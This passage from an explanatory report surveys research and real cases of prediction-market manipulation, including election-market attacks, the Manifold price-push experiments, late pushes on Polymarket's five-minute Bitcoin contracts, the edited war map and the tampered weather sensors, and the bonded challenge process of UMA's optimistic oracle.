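| Deck and colleagues | 1 trader with a third of the money | Varied | No | Price uninformative |

One possible explanation is that traders can correct a bias if they know its direction. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the expected part of a manipulator's order has no effect on the price, and traders in the 2006 experiment seem to have allowed for manipulation in this way. But knowing the direction was not enough in the experiment on closing prices, where everyone knew that manipulators wanted a higher price. Traders had to guess whether a manipulator was present and had only seconds to react. A varying target doesn't seem to guarantee the manipulator's success either, since observers who saw every order could still forecast fairly well when the target switched between 0 and 100.

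Wealth does not explain the pattern either. Manipulators made up half of the market in the 2006 experiment and did no measurable harm, while a single manipulator with a twelfth of the resources distorted the closing price. Wealth probably still matters, as it did in the simulation by Smart and colleagues. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, manipulators took part in more than half of all trades, which they could hardly have done without plenty of cash. But no experiment varied only the manipulators' wealth.

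The explanation that best fits the results is how much manipulators could lose on trades compared with what they could gain by misleading others. In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, a manipulator could gain at most 200 units by misleading the observers and started each round with cash and tickets worth about 300, so heavy trading losses could wipe out the bonus. Trading losses also counted in the managers' experiment, but a manipulator held cash and contracts worth only 250 units and stood to gain 1,400 if the managers chose the policy the manipulator wanted instead of the right one. Prices there were noticeably less accurate. In the two experiments where trading losses did not count, manipulators did serious damage.

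*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) provides some more direct evidence that cost matters. Participants traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each of two urns. In one version, the experimenters drew from the urn with the higher price and cancelled all trades on the other. A trader could therefore push down one urn's price at no cost, so that the draw would come from the urn on which they had a better bet. People who traded alone did this. The manipulation disappeared when there was one other trader, who could move the prices again and leave the manipulator with a losing trade. This shows that the risk of a loss can deter manipulators, but it doesn't show that other traders will correct a manipulator who goes ahead anyway.

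This explanation is tentative because the experiments differed in several ways at once. The manipulators who did the most damage to forecasts were also rich and knew the truth. Those who distorted closing prices needed to succeed for only a moment. Rounds of two or three minutes may also give other traders too little time to correct prices, although even weeks of trading did not fully undo the price changes that Rasooly and Rozzi made in real markets.

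If cost is what matters, the early experiments, with their mild incentives, are a poor guide to how attackers behave when they have a lot to gain outside the market. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe such a case from the stock market. On the last trading day of February 1999, managers at RT Capital, a Canadian investment company, bought shares at an inflated price to raise the reported value of their portfolio. The trades cost them about $1,200 and added $3.2 million to the value of their holdings.

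## Attempts to move prices in real prediction markets

Real prediction markets stay open for weeks or months, so traders can look for new information and have longer to correct a false price than the few minutes they had in the laboratory. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined attempts to move prices in three election markets. Prices moved almost every time but usually returned to near their old level within minutes, hours or days.

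### Attacks on election markets

On 15 October 2004, the contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at 54 on TradeSports, an exchange based in Dublin. Shortly after 2:30 pm in New York, a single trader began to sell. Within a few minutes, the price dropped to 40, bounced to 50 and then fell to 10. In a normal three-minute period that autumn, the price moved less than a tenth of a point. Buyers came back almost at once. Rhode and Strumpf found that five minutes after the selling began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level.

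About $21,000 of contracts changed hands during the attack. If the seller had bought them all back straight afterwards, they would have lost at least $2,700 to the traders on the other side, which is the transfer that Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. In another attack, on 13 September, heavy selling lowered Bush's price by 13 points in 14 minutes, and the price stayed significantly lower for another 45 minutes. A slow recovery reduces an attacker's loss, and this one was slow enough that the seller could have bought the contracts back at a profit of up to $1,600.

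The October seller did not keep Bush's price down, but may not have needed to if the aim was publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* and *Time* both covered the episode, and the attack was cheap compared with a full-page advertisement in the *Journal*, which would have cost about $200,000. The publicity may not have helped, though, since the coverage included a statement from TradeSports that one investor had caused the fall.

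#### Betting in New York, 1880–1944

Before scientific polling, newspapers reported the odds from a large betting market in New York. Betting commissioners held the stakes of both sides and usually took 5% of the winnings. In 1916 they handled $158 million in 2000 prices, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic organisation, was said to keep a special fund for betting. Even so, the favourite lost only one presidential election, in 1916.

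Rhode and Strumpf found 46 accusations of foul play in the newspapers of the period. In 19 of them, someone had supposedly placed real bets to shift the odds. The other 27 concerned sham bets between friends, or offers that the bettor withdrew as soon as anyone accepted. These had little effect on prices. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about two points on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. It rose by about 12 points over two days around an alleged Democratic attack before falling sharply.

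Prices recovered more slowly when state and city races were included. Five days after an alleged Democratic attack, the price was still above its range of the previous week. The median accusation of real manipulation came four days before the vote, so a five-day distortion could have lasted until election day.

These accusations are unproven, and some of the price changes may have reflected real news. Most of the accusations were against supporters of the favourite, and favourites won more often than their odds implied. If the accusations are true, many of the manipulators were making the odds more accurate, and traders who pushed prices back were undoing that improvement.

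#### Random trades in Iowa, 2000

Outsiders cannot be sure why someone traded, so one of the two researchers made the trades himself. During the 2000 presidential campaign, he made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa that let each person invest up to $500. The trades were worth $3,116 in total, or about 2% of the market's volume. He used a digit from the previous day's Dow Jones stock index to choose which party to favour, so the trades contained no information about the election. He traded late in the evening, when few people were online to respond.

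The trades moved prices by about 4% on average in the first half hour. Half of that effect had disappeared within two hours, and all of it within 12. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 11 trades, and Rhode and Strumpf could not statistically distinguish the effect remaining after two hours from zero.

The exchange offered two contracts on the same election. One paid out according to a candidate's share of the vote, and the other paid $1 if the candidate received the most votes. When the experimenter traded only one, the price of the other hardly moved, which suggests that traders did not believe there was news. When he traded both at once, as someone with real news probably would, the effect on prices lasted about a day.

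In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and later cancelled them. The odds moved visibly, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Some bettors seem to have treated the bets as information, and others did not. The experiment tests whether a large bet misleads other bettors, but not whether they would risk money to correct the odds, because Camerer's cancellations did that for them.

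All of these studies measure whether a price returned to its earlier level after an attack. None compares the accuracy of attacked and untouched markets, so they can show that a market is robust but not that an attack made it more accurate.

### Two large bettors with disputed motives

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, analysed every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, the successor to TradeSports. One of the 6,300 accounts bet only on Mitt Romney or against Barack Obama. It supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks. When Obama won, its owner lost nearly $6.9 million.

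On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade had open orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices of 28 to 30, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Trading records later showed that most of these orders came from the same account. Anyone who thought Obama's chances were better than 71% could buy his contracts, but the price would not rise until buyers had filled the orders. Filling them would have taken over $100,000, and traders had no quick way to send more money to Intrade.

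Meanwhile, Obama's price was rising on Betfair, a larger exchange. The Romney buyer spent more than $375,000 between 7:30 and about 9 pm to hold Intrade's price in place, then withdrew. Obama's price on Intrade jumped almost immediately to the Betfair level.

For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price was five to ten points higher on Betfair than on Intrade. Traders could profit from the gap, but doing so required a lot of capital. Suppose an Obama contract that pays $1 costs 70 cents on Intrade and 77 on Betfair. A trader who buys one on Intrade and sells one on Betfair gains seven cents whoever wins, but must deposit 70 cents with Intrade and 23 cents with Betfair and leave all 93 cents there until the election. Betfair also took 2% to 5% of winnings. If Romney won, a 5% fee would cut the gain to about three cents. Exchanging dollars for pounds would reduce it further.

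#### What the Romney buyer might have wanted

Rothschild and Sethi consider three explanations:

- **A sincere bet.** The trader may simply have thought that Romney would win. Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair, so a sincere bettor should have bought them there, although using Betfair was harder for Americans.
- **Insurance.** The trader may have owned investments that would lose value if Romney won. In 2004, US share prices had risen and fallen with Bush's chances. But they did not rise with Romney's chances in 2012: when Obama performed badly in the first debate, share prices fell slightly. A bet on Romney would therefore have been poor insurance for a trader who was betting on a fall in the whole stock market, though it might have worked for some particular shares.
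- **Manipulation.** The trader may have wanted Romney to look competitive, to keep up donations, morale and turnout. Seven million dollars is a large loss for one person but small beside the $2.6 billion spent on that year's presidential race.

They find manipulation the most plausible explanation but cannot rule out a sincere bet. They also doubt that the trading achieved any political purpose, because anyone could see that Intrade's prices differed from Betfair's, and people were already discussing possible manipulation before the vote.

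In 2024, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket. Smart and colleagues cite this as a case of a large trader temporarily raising a candidate's odds. Trump won, so the bets paid out.

#### Why the two kinds of trader look alike

The French trader may not have known any more than the Romney buyer did, because one election result is very weak evidence of what a buyer knew. Suppose the market price implies that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning when a large buyer appears. The buyer may be a manipulator who knows nothing, in which case the chance is still 60%, or may have good evidence that it is 70%. Someone who considers these equally likely should raise the probability that the buyer had evidence from 50% to only 54% if the candidate wins, and lower it to 43% if the candidate loses.

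Traders have even less evidence while the market is open, although the way someone trades offers a few clues. An informed trader has a reason to trade slowly and quietly in order to buy cheaply, while a manipulator wants the price to move. The TradeSports seller, who sold at prices down to 10 when the contract had just been worth 54, does not look like someone trying to make money. The Romney buyer is harder to classify. Nearly three-quarters of the account's trades, by volume, came from orders that waited for someone else to accept them, which is also how patient investors trade. But leaving huge orders open while votes are being counted lets better-informed people take the other side. In any case, a careful manipulator can copy an investor's habits.

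This uncertainty limits how far other traders should correct a price. Suppose a large buyer has pushed the candidate from 60 to 70. If the buyer is equally likely to have had good evidence for 70 or to be a manipulator, the contract is worth 65, so others should sell only until the price falls to 65. If the buyer was in fact a manipulator, the price is still five points too high, even though the other traders judged the odds correctly.

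### Small random pushes on Manifold

From December 2023 to April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose users trade with a play currency called mana. They pushed the prices of some markets by five points and left the others alone. At the time, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity, and they also competed for places on a leaderboard. An automated market maker set the prices, which had a good record. For example, events priced at around 40% happened about 40% of the time.

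The average market in the experiment had 27 traders. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those where pushing the price five points in either direction would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. They mainly compared the markets they pushed up with those they pushed down. Just after the pushes, the two groups' average prices were ten points apart. Reversion is the share of a forced price change that later traders undo.

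| Time since the push | Gap between the two groups | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The last row includes 46 markets that had already settled, where an old push could no longer affect the price. Without them, reversion after 60 days was 41%. The estimates also become less precise with time, because other events move the prices. After 60 days, the gap could plausibly have been from three to eight points.

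A lasting price change may do little harm to accuracy. If prices are right on average, a random push of d points adds d² to the average squared error. A gap of 5.6 points means each push still shifted the price by about 2.8 points, which adds about 8. In a market with a typical error of 15 points, this would raise the average squared error from 225 to 233 and the typical error to 15.3 points. A real manipulator would probably do more damage, since Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade in each market and someone with a goal could keep pushing the price the same way.

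#### Learning from a false price

In the model that Rasooly and Rozzi use to explain these results, each trader has an opinion about how likely the event is and bets when the price differs from it. If a push raises the price of Yes shares from 50 to 55, optimists sell some of theirs, pessimists bet more on No, and the price starts to fall. It does not fall all the way back, because traders dislike risk and have limited money. In the main simulation, which has 11 traders, the price loses only about 40% of the increase, even though nobody changes their mind. With 61 traders, who have more money between them, it falls back faster and further.

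The push lasts longer if traders also learn from the price. In the model, each trader's belief is a weighted average of their own opinion and the current price. A trader whose own opinion is 50%, and who gives a price of 55 a weight of 40%, ends up believing 52%. This trader disagrees with the market by three points instead of five, and so bets less against it. If everyone gave the price a weight of 100%, nobody would disagree with it and none of the push would wear off.

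When traders agree, for example if they all start out sure that the chance is 50%, it is hard to keep the price away from their shared estimate. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that this may partly explain why racetrack odds recovered so quickly, since regular bettors probably have similar ideas of what the odds should be.

The model implies that prices should recover faster in busier markets and in markets where traders have another source of estimates, and the data broadly fit this. The table shows how much prices had reverted after one week.

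| Characteristic of the market | Reversion in markets with it | Reversion in other markets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Same question on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Only the pushes were random, so these comparisons do not show what caused the differences. For example, questions that appear on Metaculus may also be the ones that more people care about. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the push had reversed after a week.

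#### The same experiment with real money

People may be less careful with charity donations than with their own money. In late 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They moved prices up or down by four points rather than five, because their first results were public by then and repeated five-point jumps might have looked suspicious. The trades cost $15.72 on average.

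The results were similar to those in the play-money markets. The gap between the two groups shrank over six days but did not disappear. Among markets with recent trading, reversion was 43%, compared with 51% in the play-money markets, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. The experiment ended in February 2025, when Manifold closed most of the real-money markets. The results suggest that real money alone does not make prices recover, though the typical market was tiny compared with those on Polymarket.

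### Why some prices recover in minutes and others take months

| Attack | Size | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | 44 points | About five minutes |
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | 13 points | About an hour |
| Iowa, winner contract only, 2000 | About 7% of the price | About five hours |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | 5 points | Less than half undone after 60 days |

One explanation is that large pushes are easier to recognise as manipulation. Traders would have heard of any news that could plausibly cut Bush's chances from 54% to 10% in three minutes, and anyone who bought at 10 stood to make 44 points when the price recovered. A five-point change could reflect a new poll or a well-informed trader. The two TradeSports attacks fit this explanation, since the smaller one took longer to wear off, but they are only two events. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that medium-sized pushes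 have the largest lasting effect, because tiny ones change little and traders don't believe huge ones. They did not test this, since all the pushes in each experiment were the same size.

The size of the price change cannot be the whole explanation. Trades in Iowa's winner contract typically moved the price by only two or three cents, less than the pushes on Manifold, yet most of the effect had gone by the next day.

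#### Too little reward for correctors

The Iowa exchange had about a thousand active traders watching two closely related contracts. Manifold's traders were spread over thousands of markets, and nobody had traded in most of the experiment's markets in the previous day, so an attempt to move a price there could go unnoticed for some time.

The reward for noticing the manipulation was also tiny. Under the basic version of Manifold's pricing rule, someone who spends 200 mana to raise a price from 50 to 55 receives about 380 shares. A trader who knows that the true chance is 50% and moves the price back can expect to gain about ten mana, worth a ten-cent donation. That is hardly worth the time it takes a person to read the question. Automated traders, which do a large part of the trading on Manifold, can act on smaller gains but may be unable to detect whether a five-point jump reflects news.

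Rasooly and Rozzi expect a five-point push to fade more slowly in a very large market, because it would be expensive to reverse and would look more like the work of somebody with information. Intrade in 2012 provides some support for this. It was the largest exchange for that election, yet its traders could not break through one person's orders.

#### Nowhere else to look

For Manifold questions that also appeared on Metaculus, traders had a second estimate to compare with the market price. A second estimate may have helped prices recover in Iowa too, where traders could check the price of each contract against the other. Prices there took longer to recover when the experimenter had traded both contracts.

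Some pricing errors last even without manipulation because hardly anyone has the information to correct them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 Manifold markets where people invited others to bet on their personal plans, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets on outside events. The people who made the plans accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, while the creators of markets on outside events accounted for 9%. Strangers could have profited by betting on No, but they did not know how the plans were going.

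#### A manipulator who keeps buying

Intrade's traders could look at Betfair for a second estimate, but they didn't have enough money on Intrade to correct the price. The Romney buyer also kept adding new orders, whereas the researchers in Iowa and on Manifold mostly tried to move the price once and then waited.

Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 ordinary bettors and one whale whose opinion never changes. When the price settles, its error equals the whale's share of all the money multiplied by the error in the whale's opinion. If the whale has a quarter of the money and values a contract worth 60 at 80, the price settles at 65. The other bettors do not remove this five-point error because each risks only a limited amount when the price is close to their own estimate. With the simulation's settings, the whale needed about 40% of the money, or 67 times the average bettor's budget,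 to cause a serious error. Well-informed bettors made larger profits when a whale was present, but this incentive did not fully correct the price.

A whale who sincerely believes in a target price has the same effect on the market as a manipulator with the same money and target. The whale can also make the price more accurate. If the contract is really worth 80 and everyone else thinks it is worth 60, the whale moves the price five points closer to 80.

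Smart and colleagues also varied how much the ordinary bettors copied the market price. Moderate copying barely slowed the price's recovery. The price recovered much more slowly only when bettors relied on it almost entirely, and it then swung back and forth. But in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, learning from the price makes the effect of a manipulation last longer. The results probably differ because the simulated bettors receive new information about the election in every round, which keeps moving their beliefs towards the truth, while the traders in Rasooly and Rozzi's model have only their original opinions. A presidential election, with new polls every few days, is probably closer to the simulation than an obscure question on Manifold, which may go weeks without news.

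## Contracts whose settlement traders can influence

A trader who corrects a manipulated price can count on being paid only if the manipulator cannot influence the settlement. With some contracts, traders may be able to change the event itself, the record of it, or the decision that the price forecasts.

### How a late trade can decide a five-minute bet

In Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, Up shares pay out if Bitcoin ends the window at or above its starting price, and Down shares pay out otherwise. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled the contract by comparing two single readings of a price that the data service Chainlink computes from many exchanges. A large purchase on one big exchange can be enough to move that combined price, because traders who exploit price gaps between exchanges keep prices on the exchanges close together.

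Suppose a trader has bought 9,000 Up shares at 20 cents each, for $1,800. Ten seconds before the close, Bitcoin is 0.02% below its opening price. The trader buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin, which raises its price by 0.04% and makes Up the winner. The trader pays an average of 0.02% more than the old price, so reselling at the old price loses about $340. Exchange fees of 0.1% each way would add $3,400 to that loss. The Up shares pay $9,000, which leaves a profit of nearly $3,500.

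In the earlier examples, manipulators lost money because they bought contracts for more than they were worth. This trader bought Up shares at a fair price and then made them worth more. Anyone who had correctly seen that Bitcoin had fallen and bought Down at 80 cents lost the whole stake.

Traders can still profit from correcting the price of Bitcoin by selling at the inflated price and buying back for less a few seconds later, but by then the contract has settled. Holders of Down could sell Bitcoin themselves before the close, but then the side willing to trade more Bitcoin wins, whichever side was right.

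In a model by Dai and colleagues, the possibility of such pushes also hurts people who bet in windows where nobody pushes. Suppose early selling has taken Bitcoin below its opening price, and someone then buys for ordinary reasons. In a market without manipulators, the purchase would bring the price back to the opening level and give Up an even chance. If the market maker suspects a push, it raises the price by less, which leaves Bitcoin below its opening price and makes Up more likely to lose. In their numerical example, an Up share that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time.

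Manipulation always makes the price of Bitcoin less informative in this model. This need not contradict Hanson and Oprea, because the model doesn't let traders respond to a manipulator in the ways that could improve accuracy. Each informed trader can buy or sell only one unit, and nobody can pay for more research. Such responses seem unlikely to matter much in the last ten seconds of a five-minute bet, when there is no time for research.

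### Evidence of pushes at the close

The five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after that date. After the launch, net order flow, the difference between aggressive buying and selling, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window relative to the rest of the window. The increase was far larger in windows where the contract was still priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. Order flow at the close was about 3.9 times as high in those windows as in others, after adjusting for earlier trading activity.

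The price changes also tended to partly reverse. In the close contests, about a quarter of the price move in the final ten seconds disappeared within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in other windows. There was no such reversal before the launch. A price move caused by news should not reverse in this way.

To study outcomes, Dai and colleagues selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. In these 1,613 windows, which they call manipulated, net order flow in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times its typical level earlier in the same window. They did not use the contract's price or outcome to select the windows. The table shows how often the underdog won.

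| Favourite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins in normal windows | Underdog wins when a push favours it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100 cents | 1% | 34% |

Sides that the market had priced at 90% or more lost about a third of the time when a push went against them. This does not prove that traders meant to change the result, because a burst of buying moves the price whatever the reason, and some bursts follow real news. The stronger evidence of intent is that the bursts grew when the contract launched, were largest where they could change the result, and partly reversed straight afterwards.

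#### Who made the money

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, under the account, or wallet, that made it. Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Only 821 of about 243,000 wallets qualified. They gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated windows, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

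The study labels these traders based on their profits, without observing their intent. Some may have been lucky or guessed which way others would push. The Binance data do not identify traders, so the study cannot match a wallet to a Bitcoin purchase. The profit figures also exclude Polymarket's fees and the cost of the pushes on Binance.

The fact that the 821 wallets broke even in normal windows doesn't prove much either. Wallets chosen because they won the most in a random tenth of all windows would also look much less successful in the others. Selection probably accounts for some of the $8.2 million.

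#### Could the pushes be hedging?

A market maker who has sold Up shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and could offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases might change the bet's result without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues reply that when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Yet pushes to Bitcoin's price reversed the expected result in many of these bets.

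The timing and size of the trades do not fit hedging either. In windows with an upward push, the market makers' exposure grew steadily over the five minutes, but nearly all the Bitcoin buying came at the end. As the last ten seconds began, the market makers were together short about 1,350 Up shares and could lose at most about $1,400, far too little to justify buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin as a hedge. The wallets labelled as manipulators held about 8,800 Up shares by the close, enough to pay for a push if trading costs were low.

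### Settling on an average, or after a longer window

On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study, Polymarket began to settle the five-minute contract on average prices over 30 seconds. A week later it extended the window to 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as much as it did under the original rule. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before 7 August with the first 79 days under the 60-second rule.

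| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the period before any of these contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Underdog wins against a 90–100% favourite when a push favours it | 27% | 2.5% |
| Underdog wins against a 90–100% favourite in normal windows | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit in manipulated windows of the 921 wallets labelled as manipulators before the change | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

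For the second period, the table uses the market's odds 60 seconds before the close, when the averaging begins. The fall in profits overstates the effect of the new rule, because any group selected for past winnings will usually do worse later, and only 323 of the 921 wallets were still trading. But selection cannot explain why late pushes stopped changing the results. The extra trading in close contests and the price reversals after settlement also disappeared.

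Manipulators could respond by pushing the price throughout the minute, or at the start of it. After an early push, they must hold the price up while other traders sell Bitcoin at the inflated price, so averaging gives those traders time to correct it before settlement. Dai and colleagues found that some order flow had moved earlier in the minute, but it was not concentrated in close contests. About as much money changed hands between traders in the windows with the largest net order flow over the whole minute as in other windows. A minute-long push might still be worthwhile if a contract's prize were much larger.

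A longer contract should also be harder to manipulate, because the price has more time to move away from its starting point, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled the same way as the five-minute one and had launched four months earlier. Net order flow rose by only about 7% in the ten seconds before the fifteen-minute contract settled, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal.

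The length of the window probably does not explain the whole difference. If Bitcoin's price follows a random walk, tripling the window makes the price about 42% less likely to end within a given small distance of where it started, but the rise in order flow was 86% smaller for the fifteen-minute contracts. The fifteen-minute estimate comes from before the five-minute contracts launched, when fewer traders may have known about the strategy. After that launch, price reversals were deeper when both contracts settled at the same moment, perhaps because pushing the price once could win both bets.

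### When traders help to decide the outcome

Averaging works for Bitcoin because one trader can move its price only briefly. It would not help in a company's market on whether a project will meet its deadline, because the employees who know most about the project can also speed it up or slow it down. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses such a market. Optimists bet on success and then have a reason to work for it, while pessimists bet on failure and have a reason to obstruct the project. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some of the work is wasted.

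The efforts do not usually cancel exactly. Suppose one employee thinks the project has a 40% chance of success, another thinks it has a 10% chance, and each can double or halve the odds. Doubling the odds raises the optimist's estimate by 17 points, to 57%, while halving them lowers the pessimist's by only roughly 5 points, to 5%. The optimist therefore gains more from the effort and pushes harder, which makes the project more likely to succeed than it was before the market opened. If both thought success likely, the pessimist would push harder.

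Everyone in this model knows that the others can interfere, and the price reflects their efforts. The price can therefore be a good forecast of an outcome that the market has changed, but managers do not learn from it how the project would have gone without the market.

The price can be even less useful when traders coordinate. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models a case in which Alice and Bob each have private evidence about something, such as the quality of a teacher, and each will vote yes or no. A contract pays $100 if both vote yes, $50 if they split and nothing if both vote no. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. If he doesn't, he votes honestly.

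Suppose they use an automated market maker with a common scoring rule, scaled to $100, and the price starts at 50. If Alice raises it to 90 and votes yes, Bob can earn $1 by voting yes too, or $16 by voting no and moving the price back to 50, in which case Alice loses $16. Alice therefore stops at 75, where Bob earns $6.25 whichever way he votes. He votes yes and moves the price to 100, and Alice earns $18.75. The market's sponsor pays both of them.

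The final price matches the vote, but Bob's evidence has no effect on either. Alice's price of 75 shows only that she thought Bob's evidence was more likely to favour yes than no. When Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote, so her price is an honest estimate of it. But in an example from Chakraborty and Das's *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), where Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's evidence favours yes, she stops giving an honest estimate once the chance that he trades exceeds only about 5%.

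Two voters are an extreme case, and one person in a large electorate has little reason to change their vote to win a bet. The model is more relevant to committees, sports referees and small groups that decide how a contract settles.

### When a price changes the decision it forecasts

A trader with no control over an outcome may still influence it by misleading whoever makes the decision. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) studies a company that looks at its own share price before deciding on an investment. Traders sometimes know things that the company's managers do not, such as how strong future demand will be, so a fall in the price may be a good reason to cancel the investment.

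Suppose the investment is equally likely to add $100 to the value of each share or to subtract $60, so it is worth $20 a share on average. The share price includes $30 for the investment, because informed traders might warn the company against it if it is bad. A speculator who has learned nothing knows that they have no warning to give, and that the investment is therefore worth only $20 a share.

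The speculator sells short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. When random orders from other traders hide the sale, the speculator receives the full price and gains an average of $10 a share if the company goes ahead with the investment. If the speculator keeps selling and pushes the price down far enough, managers conclude that somebody has bad news and cancel. The investment is then worth nothing, and the speculator gains $30 a share.

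A trader who tries to correct a false price cannot count on profiting here, because the false price has changed the company's value. A trader who correctly judges the investment to be worth $20, and buys when the price includes only $10 for it, loses that $10 when the company cancels. The price ends up matching the company's value, but the company has given up an investment that was worthwhile on average.

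The same strategy does not work with purchases, because a speculator who bought shares and misled the company into a bad investment would lower the value of those shares. Goldstein and Guembel argue that this asymmetry could justify restrictions on short selling. Such restrictions would also make it harder for traders with genuine bad news to reveal it.

Manipulation is most likely when the investment is risky and not very profitable on average, and when managers expect to learn a lot from the market. An unmanipulated price would also help managers most in these cases. They could protect themselves by giving the price less weight, but they would then lose some of the information it provides.

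### When someone changes the record

Many contracts settle on a published record of an event, and changing the record can be much easier than changing the event. In November 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. According to the rules reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, Yes would win if any part of a particular intersection turned red on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington, even if Russia later lost the intersection.

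Someone at the institute edited the map to show a Russian advance across the intersection, although there was little sign of one on the ground. The contract settled as Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map (404 Media, *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*). Users had put $1.3 million into the market (Responsible Statecraft, *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*). Some winners made as much as 33,000%, which means they had bought shares for about 0.3 cents each and received $1 for each one.

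The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November but did not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft found that the institute had removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source said it had fired him. Nobody has established why he or anyone else made the edit, or whether the person responsible had placed a bet.

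Whatever the motive for the edit, traders who had correctly judged that Russia did not hold the intersection lost their money. Buying more No shares could not have protected them, because it would not have changed the map. The contract had a similar weakness to the five-minute Bitcoin contract, because the map had to be wrong only briefly. If the rules had required the intersection to stay red for several days, or to appear as captured on a second organisation's map, the institute would have had time to remove the edit before anyone was paid.

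The institute now adds a note to the map while staff are changing it, and another when the day's version is final. A contract could settle on the final version. But the institute told 404 Media that it objects to the use of its maps for betting, and it earns nothing from protecting Polymarket's traders.

French authorities are investigating a similar complaint. In April 2026, Polymarket users won bets on two unexpected temperature jumps at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. More than twice the usual amount was bet each time, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The national weather service inspected its station and filed a complaint for tampering with the equipment, but nobody has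 publicly proved who did it or how. A reading from a nearby weather station could expose a false one, if the contract's rules allowed its use.

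## Bonded claims that anyone may challenge

Many Polymarket contracts depend on questions that no price feed can answer, such as whether two governments have reached a deal, so someone has to read the evidence and decide. Polymarket leaves this to UMA, an "optimistic oracle". An oracle supplies a blockchain with facts about the outside world, and an optimistic one accepts the first answer it receives unless someone disputes it within a set time.

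### How UMA settles a bet

When a market is ready to settle, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, which they forfeit if a ruling goes against them. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the bond is typically $750, and anyone then has two hours to challenge the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. A first challenge leads to a new proposal. If someone challenges that one too, holders of UMA's token debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote. The winner of a dispute gets their bond back and half of the loser's.

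Voters must first lock up, or stake, their tokens. UMA gives them 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them. An answer wins if at least 65% of the staked tokens back it. Stakers who voted for another answer, or did not vote, lose some of their tokens to the majority.

A challenger therefore risks $750 to win $375, so the bonds alone justify a challenge only if the challenger is more than two-thirds sure of winning. The reward is the same whether the market holds $1,000 or $10 million. But a trader with 10,000 No shares has another reason to challenge, because they will lose up to $10,000 if a false Yes is accepted.

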